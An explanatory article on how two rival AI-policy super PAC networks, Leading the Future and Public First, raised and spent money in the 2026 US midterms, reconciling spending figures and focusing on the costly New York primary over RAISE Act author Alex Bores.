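# How AI super PACs changed their campaign tactics in the 2026 US midterms

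## The two AI super PAC networks and what they wanted

Two rival super PAC networks spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2026 US midterms over how government should regulate artificial intelligence. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and a single set of national rules, started in August 2025 with money from technology investors and the president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, started later that year. It is led by two former members of Congress, and its best-known backer is the AI company Anthropic. Each network paid for ads supporting both Democrats and Republicans. Both spent heavily in the spring and summer primaries and far less before the general election on November 3. An analysis of the spending published by the news site The Intercept on October 29 argued that public hostility to AI, in both parties, had made the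 groups change their tactics.

### Super PACs and the nonprofits behind them

A traditional political action committee (PAC) can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC cannot give money to candidates, but it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate the spending with the candidates it helps. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces this arrangement to two court rulings in 2010 rather than an act of Congress. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own money on election advertising. In *SpeechNow*, an appeals court held that the government could not limit contributions to committees that only spend independently.

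Super PACs spend money on independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects campaign finance reports and enforces the federal rules. Its *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines an independent expenditure as payment for a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, made without coordinating with that candidate or a party. The message can use a phrase like "Smith for Congress", but it doesn't have to if a reasonable person could only take it as a call to elect or defeat someone. The definition doesn't require the message to mention the issue the spender cares about, so an AI super PAC can pay for an ad that never mentions AI. The spender must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the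 election.

Super PACs must also name their donors to the FEC, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the original source of the money may stay hidden. One such nonprofit is the 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, named after a section of the tax code. It may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. According to Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, these groups report their substantial donors to the tax authorities, but the public generally cannot see who those donors are.

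### Why a primary can settle a seat

In most congressional elections, voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, and the nominees face each other in the November general election. Primaries often exclude independents and draw far fewer voters than general elections, according to Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026). In a safe seat, which independent raters are confident one party will win, that party's primary effectively decides who takes office.

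Most seats are safe. Merica (2026), in *The midterms are over. Sort of*, reported a count by the reform group Unite America: the primaries had effectively decided 383 of the 435 House seats, with just over 9% of eligible voters taking part in the ones that mattered. Unite America campaigns for nonpartisan primaries and has a reason to like that number. But the nonpartisan Cook Political Report was no more encouraging. It rated 414 seats as at least leaning to one party on October 22, as News From The States' *Most US House races aren’t competitive* (2026) reported, which leaves 21 toss-ups. (A leaning seat can still change hands, so the two counts do not measure quite the same thing.)

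This makes primaries attractive to an outside spender. A few hundred thousand dollars makes little difference in a close November race, where both parties and their allies are buying airtime, but it can pay for a large part of what voters see in a crowded primary for an open seat. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, accounted for nearly half of all ad spending on behalf of Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a House seat in Texas. The same network pledged $1.5 million for three candidates in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News observed that outside money could prove decisive there because all three faced primary challengers. Money spent in a safe seat before the primary may determine who sits in Congress, whereas later spending mostly buys the goodwill of a nominee who was going to win anyway.

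### The Fairshake model

Both networks took their method from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Under this strategy, an industry gathers a fund larger than any single candidate can match. It rewards friends in both parties so that it has allies whoever wins, and it spends heavily to beat a few prominent critics as a warning to others. Fairshake worked through a Democratic affiliate, Protect Progress, and a Republican one, Defend American Jobs. Its most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost to Bernie Moreno after Fairshake spent an extraordinary amount on Moreno's side. Brown ran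 for the Senate again in 2026, and The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* described his rhetoric on crypto this time as "notably more muted".

Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, the crypto tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. CNBC treats the law as a result of the spending, but the order of events alone doesn't prove that. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI committees were backing candidates who already agreed with them, not converting anyone. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice put more weight on fear, saying that legislators who expect an industry to spend again will at least listen to it and may hesitate to cross it. Both accounts can be true, since a fund can help elect allies in some districts and frighten politicians in others.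 In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, independent researcher Molly White said of the AI groups' spending that one new member of Congress would hardly change AI policy, but a defeat could serve as a threat to other candidates.

Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and Democratic megadonor who had supported Fairshake, broke with it in 2024 over its support for Moreno. A year later he was a founding supporter of Leading the Future, which Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, identified at its launch as a copy of Fairshake's crypto operation.

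### Leading the Future

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the full launch announcement. In it, the network promises to elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale", to fight any policy that would "stifle innovation", hand China the lead in AI or keep the technology's benefits from reaching people, and to oppose supporters of such policies. The founding supporters were Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Conway, the investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Some of the industry's donors later withdrew. OpenAI itself is not on the list, but news coverage tends to treat the network as OpenAI's side of the quarrel because Brockman helps run the company and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it.

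Two strategists, one Republican and one Democratic, lead the operation. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm whose clients include much of the Republican congressional leadership. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the network would side with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, in favoring lighter regulation of the industry.

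The central super PAC mostly does not buy advertising itself. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, uses FEC filings to show that it passes money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also lists a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, as a linked group that need not disclose its donors. Under the launch announcement, the network's nonprofit side was to handle policy work, scorecards on legislators and rapid-response campaigns.

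The split by party lets donors support only one side. Conway gave only to Think Big, and Lonsdale gave only to American Mission. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter campaign finance rules, gave The Intercept another reason for the split. She said Republican voters will not trust a message from a group that also supports Democrats, and vice versa.

Meta joined neither network and funded its own committees. It gave $45 million to one that fights state AI bills and a combined $65 million to two others, one supporting Republicans and the other supporting Democrats.

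### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First explicitly to counter Leading the Future, and planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the commentator danieleth had expected the AI industry to gain the kind of political dominance that crypto enjoyed unless something changed, and saw Public First as that change.

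Unlike its rival, the network is centred on a nonprofit, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, rather than a super PAC. The nonprofit gives money to three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, which Carson leads, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, which Stewart leads. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the three were "aligned" with Public First Action but independent of it, and that Public First Action had not established them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that a 501(c)(4) that holds events and runs polls has no great need to publish its donors, but one that funds super PACs lets donors pay for campaign ads anonymously.

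Anthropic gave to Public First Action in its own name, announcing $20 million on February 12 (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). It barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in the second quarter. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that gift, along with more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Not every donor followed the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, since some OpenAI employees were funding the opposition to a fund that their own president had helped start.

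Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics still suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would benefit it. Anthropic answers that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. Neither argument does much to settle the question of motive, because a rule can burden a company and still burden its competitors more.

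### What the totals count

News reports have given very different sums for the same groups, so the figures are easier to follow with their dates and definitions. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* put Leading the Future and its affiliates at more than $140 million. Two months later, NPR put Leading the Future at more than $75 million. The largest figure for Public First Action is the group's own, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

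| Date | Sum | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100 million | Commitments to Leading the Future at launch | Georgia CEO |
| End of 2025 | $50.1 million | Leading the Future's receipts for the year in FEC filings | Axios |
| February 2026 | over $125 million | Leading the Future's announced total | Axios |
| February 2026 | nearly $50 million | Public First Action's reported total | Axios |
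| April 2026 | over $140 million | Announced total for Leading the Future and its affiliates | Axios |
| June 2026 | over $75 million | Leading the Future's total as NPR reported it | Michigan Public |
| End of June 2026 | over $80 million | Public First Action's announced total | Axios |
| Early November 2026 | $125 million | Leading the Future's funding in FEC filings | Koltai |

The larger early figures for Leading the Future are totals the group announced, while the smaller ones count money it had received. The difference was presumably pledges and money held by the affiliated nonprofit. Filings show that the group raised $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, with the $25 million coming entirely from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Together, these amounts account for the $75 million NPR reported in June. The total in filings did not reach $125 million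 until the eve of the election, about nine months after the group first announced that sum, so about $50 million arrived in the second half of the year.

Much of the money stayed in the central fund. By early November, the fund had disclosed paying out about $52 million, including $20 million to each party arm. It sent each arm $15 million between January and June, which leaves at most $5 million per arm for all other months combined, including the general election campaign.

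No comparable check exists for Public First Action, because the FEC does not have access to its accounts. Its three super PACs reported receiving a total of $24.3 million from it. The filings do not show whether the rest of the $80 million went to public education and lobbying or was still in the bank.

### The argument over preemption

The two networks disagreed most clearly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Congress had passed no general law on AI, but several states had passed their own. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to limit state AI laws through a budget package, but the Senate dropped the provision. The AI Now Institute, which opposes such limits, notes another attempt that year through the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework urging it to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to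 adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and confuses companies that operate in more than one state. Opponents say that states can act quickly and fit the rules to their own needs, and that waiting for a gridlocked Congress may mean having no rules.

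Leading the Future's stated goal is a "national regulatory framework". Public First Action says its goal is "an AI Policy agenda supporting safeguards". The Texas Tribune found three priorities on its website: keeping state authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Anthropic's February announcement adds export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

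The two networks' positions are closer than their competing ads suggest. Vlasto denied to CNBC that Leading the Future opposed state laws as such. In May the network endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington could produce a comprehensive federal approach. Anthropic opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Hardly anyone on either side considers fifty separate sets of state rules ideal. They disagree about how strict a federal law has to be before the states give up their own.

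New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul had lawmakers weaken the reporting requirements and penalties before it became law. Leading the Future supported the final version, yet spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger one, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Its position could equally reflect a desire for more uniform state laws, since the changes brought New York's law closer to California's, or a preference for weaker rules.

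By July Anthropic was asking for more than it had in February. It said that transparency alone was no longer enough and that government should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This was far from "minimally burdensome" regulation. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties, so neither network could get the federal law it wanted by helping only one party.

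## From contested primaries to safe seats: what The Intercept counted

Five days before the election, The Intercept published *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), in which politics reporter Matt Sledge compared the two networks' FEC spending records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly ones where the outcome was in doubt, and had then cut back sharply. Only 5% of their independent expenditures (which Sledge calls "direct expenditures") had gone to contested general election races. Sledge and the outside observers in the article took this as a sign that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become and was avoiding the races that could decide control of Congress.

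The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put the general election total at $8.5 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, breaks that sum down as of October 26 into $7.4 million from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First, which had spent nothing on the general election until a few days earlier. The summary also reports that 31% of Leading the Future's general election money had gone to races that were competitive by the measure of the analytics site FiftyPlusOne, which looks at odds with the headline percentage. All of the money in those competitive races was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

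The networks' spending fell 83%, from $50.7 million in the primaries to $8.5 million afterward. Part of the fall came from a single race, the New York primary, where they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. That total closely matches the figures from Citation Needed, a newsletter that independently tracks the same filings. It reports that Public First spent $13.2 million for Bores, and its *Leading the Future* reports that the other network spent $8.2 million against him. Without that race, primary spending was $29.4 million and the fall was 71%, so spending slowed outside New York too. However, Sledge's count stopped eight days before the vote, and the article acknowledged that spending might surge at the last minute.

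The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case is ongoing. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge's article disclosed this. The lawsuit is a reason to look closely at the article's explanation, which the public filings don't help verify. It is no reason to distrust the sums, which come from those filings and which other people have counted separately.

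### How 5% and 31% fit together

The 31% is a share of what Leading the Future spent on the general election, while the 5% is a share of everything both networks had spent on candidates since the start of the cycle, including primaries. The calculation below reconstructs both percentages from the published figures, but The Intercept may have used unrounded sums and a slightly different list of races.

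| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All independent expenditures by both networks | $50.7 million + $8.5 million | $59.2 million |
| Share in contested general election races | 5% of $59.2 million | $2.96 million |
| Leading the Future's part of that | 31% of $7.4 million | $2.29 million |
| Left over for Public First | $2.96 million − $2.29 million | $0.67 million |

Leading the Future's contested spending was only 3.9% of the total, so Public First must have supplied the rest of the 5%. Because the 5% is rounded, the actual share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%, which means Public First could have contributed between about $0.4 million and about $1 million.

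Transformer's campaign finance tracker page, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, lists $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and $570,204 for Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running in Ohio's 7th district. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that $75,720 of the Poindexter money dates from April, during the primary season. Subtracting that amount leaves $1.09 million for the two races, which matches the $1.1 million that The Intercept found for Public First's entire general election effort.

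Counting both races as contested would raise the overall share to 5.7%, which rounds to 6%, while counting either one alone gives 5%. The Intercept therefore most likely rated only one of them as contested. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* also lists an undated $262,625 for Pete Ricketts in the Nebraska Senate race, some of which may belong in the total. More than one combination could produce the 5% figure, but in all of them Public First's contested spending is well under $1 million.

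The choice of denominator matters more than these details. Sledge's 5% must be a share of the whole cycle's spending, because Leading the Future's money for Graham alone was 27% of general election spending. About 14% of the networks' money went to general election races of any kind, and about 35% of that went to contested ones, which multiplies out to 5%. The figure is small mainly because the networks spent so little after the primaries, and less because of which November races they picked.

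### What counts as contested

The 35% depends heavily on one Senate seat, in South Carolina. In mid-September, *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (Wu, 2026) reported that the seat was widely considered reliably Republican, though some recent polling had made Democrats optimistic. If the seat were still counted as safe, Leading the Future would have spent nothing on competitive general election races, and the combined share for both networks would have been about 1% instead of 5%.

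American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, was already paying for ads for Graham in the Republican runoff. An early tally by Citation Needed gives only a combined total of $1,194,965 for the runoff and the general election. Her race is therefore a poor example of an AI super PAC choosing to enter a close November contest, but it is the only example on Leading the Future's side.

The network kept spending on Graham after the race tightened, reaching $5.2 million by the end of the campaign, according to Citation Needed. That is more than twice the $2.3 million implied by The Intercept's figures for October 26. Some of the difference may be runoff money, which The Intercept would have counted as primary spending. If all $5.2 million was general election spending, adding Public First's $0.67 million and dividing by the networks' final total of roughly $64 million gives a contested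 share of about 9%. The 5% figure was therefore probably somewhat low by election day, but even 9% is too small to suggest a serious attempt to influence which party ran Congress.

The line between primary and general election spending is not always clear-cut. Citation Needed counts $959,904 that Public First's Republican arm spent on Rhett Marques, a House candidate in Alabama, as general election spending. The Intercept found that Public First had spent nothing on the general election until late October, so it must have counted that money as primary spending. Reclassifying it would raise the general election total from $8.5 million to about $9.5 million. That is a noticeable increase, but the total would still be small and the overall pattern would be the same.

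A bigger difficulty is that "contested" means different things in a primary, where two or more candidates from the same party have a chance of winning, and in a general election, where both parties do. New York's 12th district had one of the most expensive primaries in the country but was a safe Democratic seat. The districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa where Leading the Future pledged money were reliably Republican. A group that supported the winner of one of those primaries and gave more money in October would appear in the data to have moved from a contested race to a safe one, even though it had stayed in the same district with the same candidate.

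The same spending can therefore yield very different percentages. If more than half of the $50.7 million went to primaries that were in doubt, as Sledge found, then at least $25.4 million did. Adding the $3 million spent on contested general election races gives at least $28.3 million, or 48% of everything the networks had spent. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, also included both stages in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). She counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if polls were close. By that standard, 72% of combined crypto and AI super PAC spending went to competitive races. Most of that money came from crypto, so the figure can't replace The Intercept's, but it does show how much the result depends on whether primaries are included.

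### Why the other counts differ

White also put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats as of November 3, about $20 million more than The Intercept's total from the week before. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported on October 16 that Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million. Two earlier points of comparison are Citation Needed's *Networks*, from the start of July, and a late-June count that Michigan Public carried from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending.

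| Up to | Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races | Michigan Public |
| Early July | $45.5 million | Leading the Future ($24.7 million) and Public First ($20.8 million) | Citation Needed |
| October 16 | $28.4 million | Leading the Future only | Hashim and Irwin |
| October 26 | $59.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First | The Intercept and Bot Mutiny |
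| November 3 | $79 million | All AI super PACs on White's list | White |
| End of campaign | $37.6 million | Leading the Future only | Citation Needed |

Most of the gap between $59.2 million and $79 million arises because The Intercept counted two networks, while White's tracker also covers others. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows two of those others, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, buying ads for Bores in June. Transformer's figures for Public First's two party arms come to $26.4 million by December 1. Adding Leading the Future's $37.6 million brings the two networks to about $64 million, which leaves roughly $15 million of the $79 million for everyone else. The other $5 million or so of the gap is spending from the last week of the campaign and differences in counting.

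Much of the variation in the totals for Leading the Future alone comes from when they were counted. Its total rose only from $24.7 million in early July to $28.4 million in mid-October, then reached $37.6 million in the last two and a half weeks of the campaign. Some of the increase came from Building the Future, an affiliate set up to support candidates friendly to data centres, which started running ads only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. If the counts are comparable, the network did about a quarter of its candidate spending for the cycle after October 16. That late increase was still modest for a group that had once announced $125 million.

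The Intercept's figures imply that Leading the Future had spent about $35 million by October 26, which would mean it spent more than $6 million in ten days. But Hashim and Irwin found only about $4.65 million in spending for the whole month before their article, so the mid-October total may have left out some recent filings.

Totals also depend on which kind of spending is counted. Transformer's *Think Big* reports that the committee of that name, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had made $18.79 million in independent expenditures as of December 1 and had spent $23.09 million in total by October 14. The second figure is larger despite its earlier cutoff because it includes costs that a committee does not report as support for or opposition to a particular candidate. A reader who compared one group's total spending with another's independent expenditures could be off by millions. Campaign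 Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, over twice the spending White found five weeks later. Some of those contributions went to nonprofits, which spend on much besides elections.

Transformer reports that Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million for Bores, while Citation Needed reports $13.2 million, though both work from FEC filings. The June filings contain runs of identical entries, including a digital ad buy of $294,142 that appears repeatedly within three days, and committees also amend their reports. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its system checks for new filings every six hours and replaces originals with amended versions. Different handling of repeats and amendments could explain the $1.8 million difference, but that is a guess. The Intercept's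 $21.3 million is consistent with the lower figure.

These differences are too small to change Sledge's main finding. The trackers' totals differ by a few million dollars, while the drop after the primaries is more than $40 million.

### Did hostility to AI cause the pullback?

Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. The group was already critical of these committees before they pulled back, as the title of its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* suggests. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, told The Intercept that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving. Public First is a rival network,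 so it had reason to describe the retreat unfavourably. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so no one who made the decisions to pull back has explained them.

Claypool and Rivera-Rodriguez may still be right. Sledge said on the podcast page that public opinion had shifted sharply in the year or so the networks had existed, and that general election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. An ad from an AI industry group could then hurt the candidate it was meant to help. Hashim and Irwin had reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier. They thought Leading the Future had failed to foresee the backlash against AI and had tied itself to positions voters would no longer accept, such as overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. They also listed causes that have little to do with voters,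 including disaffected donors and anger among OpenAI's staff.

Public First's spending is hard to square with this theory. If voters had turned against the industry, a network calling for stricter rules had less reason to hide and more reason to spend. Instead it cut back further than its rival, Leading the Future. Public First had spent about $23 million before its late general election buys, which came to $1.1 million, or under 5% of its total. Leading the Future's general election share was about a fifth. Hostility to AI might explain why an industry group cut back, but it can explain why its opponents did too only if voters disliked all AI money, regardless of what the donors wanted.

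Public First's super PACs spent little on general election candidates partly because they were running short of money. At the end of September, the Democratic arm had $670,390 in cash and the Republican arm had $632,871, and both depended on transfers from Public First Action. Public First also had other ways to spend. In October it gave $3 million to a separate super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator and longtime advocate of AI safety rules, according to Hashim and Irwin. A transfer to another committee is not an independent expenditure, so it would not appear in a count of what Public First spent on candidates. Including it would nearly quadruple the network's general election spending, but would not raise the share spent on contested races, because Wiener was running for a San Francisco seat that was certain to stay Democratic.

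### Backing people who were going to win anyway

The spending on safe seats is easier to explain than the fall in spending, because interest groups have long given money to likely winners. Winners vote on bills for two years, or six in the Senate, and may remember who helped them. Sledge also suggested on the podcast page that the aim may simply have been to buy "a few friends in Congress", and added that a handful of members who can stop a bill can be as useful as members who can pass one. This explanation doesn't require the super PACs to have changed their minds about public opinion.

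Crypto committees did much the same in 2026. In mid-October, *Back the winners* (White, 2026) reported that Fairshake had announced 32 House candidates, all incumbents and all but four in safe seats, while abandoning several reliable allies in difficult races. White thought Fairshake did this partly to inflate its win rate, since a group that supports only favourites can later cite its record as proof of its influence. Crypto and AI committees together spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and in 44 competitive ones. Twenty-six seats each drew about $150,000 in crypto money.

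Think Big's spending looks similar. Transformer lists $294,613 for Jeremy Moss, $292,419 for Valerie Hoyle, $289,695 for Yvette Clarke and $288,114 for Marilyn Strickland, four Democrats from different states. The sums are within $6,500 of one another. A campaign trying to change outcomes would presumably have spent more on candidates in trouble and less on safe ones. Near-identical amounts look more like a standard package for allies, though some of this money went to primaries and the amounts could partly reflect the cost of a typical set of mailings and ads.

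The clearest sign that goodwill mattered is that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, as Hashim and Irwin pointed out. The network was founded to elect opponents of strict AI rules, and Moran held a rather different view, so it is hard to see what else it could have wanted from him but a willingness to listen.

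The pledges in Georgia, Montana and Iowa date from the primaries, so the practice of backing candidates in safe seats did not begin after the backlash in New York. On July 2, about a week after the Bores primary, American Mission paid $252,901 for general election media supporting Kevin Hern, the Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Public First's Republican arm also supported Hern, with $808,341. The expensive fight that had accompanied this kind of spending disappeared after the primaries.

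### The price of a close race

Money also goes less far in a contested general election than in a primary. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, which uses FEC filings through November 13, counted $3.2 billion in outside spending on general election races that had been called. The AI networks' $8.5 million is about a quarter of one percent of that. The largest spender, SLF PAC, put $345.1 million into 14 races, an average of nearly $25 million per race. Leading the Future's entire remaining cash was only slightly more than that average.

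Contested races are also politically riskier. When a race could decide which party controls the House or Senate, helping one candidate hurts the other party's chances of a majority. The two AI networks needed votes from both parties to pass the laws they wanted, and had told donors and politicians that they were bipartisan. Fairshake had already lost Ron Conway's support that way, and Hashim and Irwin thought Leading the Future had repeated the mistake by courting donors from both parties and then making partisan moves. Avoiding toss-ups would be sensible for such a group even if AI were popular with voters.

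But the crypto super PAC Fairshake also needed friends in both parties, and it still put enormous sums into a contested general election. Crypto super PACs spent about $64 million on Ohio's Senate race in 2026, according to White, more than the two AI networks had spent on everything by late October. An industry can therefore follow this model and still fight for a seat that could decide the Senate. The crypto groups had, however, become more selective since 2024, when they spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats in close Senate races. In 2026 they didn't spend much more than $1 million on any Democrat in a general election.

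This comparison helps separate where the AI networks' November money went from how much of it there was, which The Intercept's account treats together. Ordinary interest-group habits are enough to explain why the money went mostly to safe seats, but they don't explain very well why there was so little of it. Something specific to the AI groups seems necessary to explain that. Public hostility is a plausible candidate, as is the trouble Leading the Future was having with its donors. The two may be hard to separate, since donors read the polls too.

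### The money it kept

Leading the Future could also have been saving its money. In April, Axios described the AI super PACs as stockpiling cash and laying the groundwork for competitive races. In July, it reported that the network still had $31 million ready for the midterms. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the money would let it go on "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That is a long-term goal, and Hunt didn't promise to spend all the money by November. The network reported $34 million in cash in late October, by The Intercept's count, enough for a much larger general election campaign than the one it chose to run.

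The size of the reserve is uncertain. Hashim and Irwin put it at a little over $20 million in mid-October and found that the central fund received no donations between July and September. The Intercept's higher figure may include later filings or more of the affiliates. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the $125 million in total funding that Koltai attributed to FEC filings in early November, because a central fund that had received that much and paid out $52 million would have had more than $70 million left. The $75.1 million that Citation Needed lists for the central fund fits the reported cash much better. This suggests that the roughly $50 million difference, which would have had to come in during the second half of the year, never arrived, or at least had not appeared in the filings these counts used.

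If so, saving looks less like a sign of confidence, because a fund that has just gone three months without a donation has to make its cash last. It can't spend freely in October and count on rich donors for more in January. A reserve would still be useful after the election as a threat to members of Congress writing an AI bill. Hashim expected Leading the Future to regroup with whichever donors still wanted to be associated with it and return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

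## The New York primary that took the most money

The two AI networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District than on any other race in 2026. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety law, and Public First backed him. By The Intercept's count, they spent $21.3 million together, about 42% of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had supported the same law. Sledge suggested that this one race, which had pushed the industry out of public view, might turn out to be the story of AI in the midterms.

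### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, 35, was a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so whoever won the primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

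In Albany, Bores had led the effort to pass the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The law requires major companies to file reports on how they guard against "catastrophic" risks, meaning ones that could injure more than 50 people, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The report's examples are an AI system melting down a nuclear power plant or engineering a new virus. The White House's proposed federal framework would nullify the law, along with other states' AI rules.

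The law requires disclosure and doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model, so it is not obvious why anyone would spend millions of dollars to keep the law's author out of Congress.

### Why Leading the Future started with Bores

Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed. It still described Bores's views as extreme. Lasher, another Assembly member and Bores's main rival for the seat, had co-sponsored the law but faced no comparable attack, so the network can't have chosen its target based on who had supported the bill.

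Bores stood out because he had led the push for AI rules in Albany and was promising to do the same in Washington. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes an explanation from Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs Chamber of Progress, a left-of-centre technology trade group. He described the choice of Bores as a signal to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show them that it would support anyone who leads such a push.

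This explanation also helps explain why the groups chose this district. A Manhattan race full of famous candidates and national reporters was a good place to make an example of someone. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that such a liberal seat was an odd investment for groups friendly to Trump. It would be odd if the groups wanted a friendly vote in Congress, since nearly any Democrat who won there would favour some regulation.

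Each camp blames the other for the escalation. Kovacevich traced Leading the Future's creation to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws and doubted that any of this would have happened otherwise. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who set up his own super PAC for Bores, said that he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation". (The company itself was not among the network's announced supporters.)

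*Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* reported that Public First Action responded early in 2026 by spending $450,000 to support Bores. That was far less than the $10 million that Bores said AI donors had pledged to stop him. In mid-June, Brown and colleagues put the Public First network's spending for Bores at a little over $6 million, still less than the $7.6 million from Leading the Future. Public First moved ahead only in the last days before the vote.

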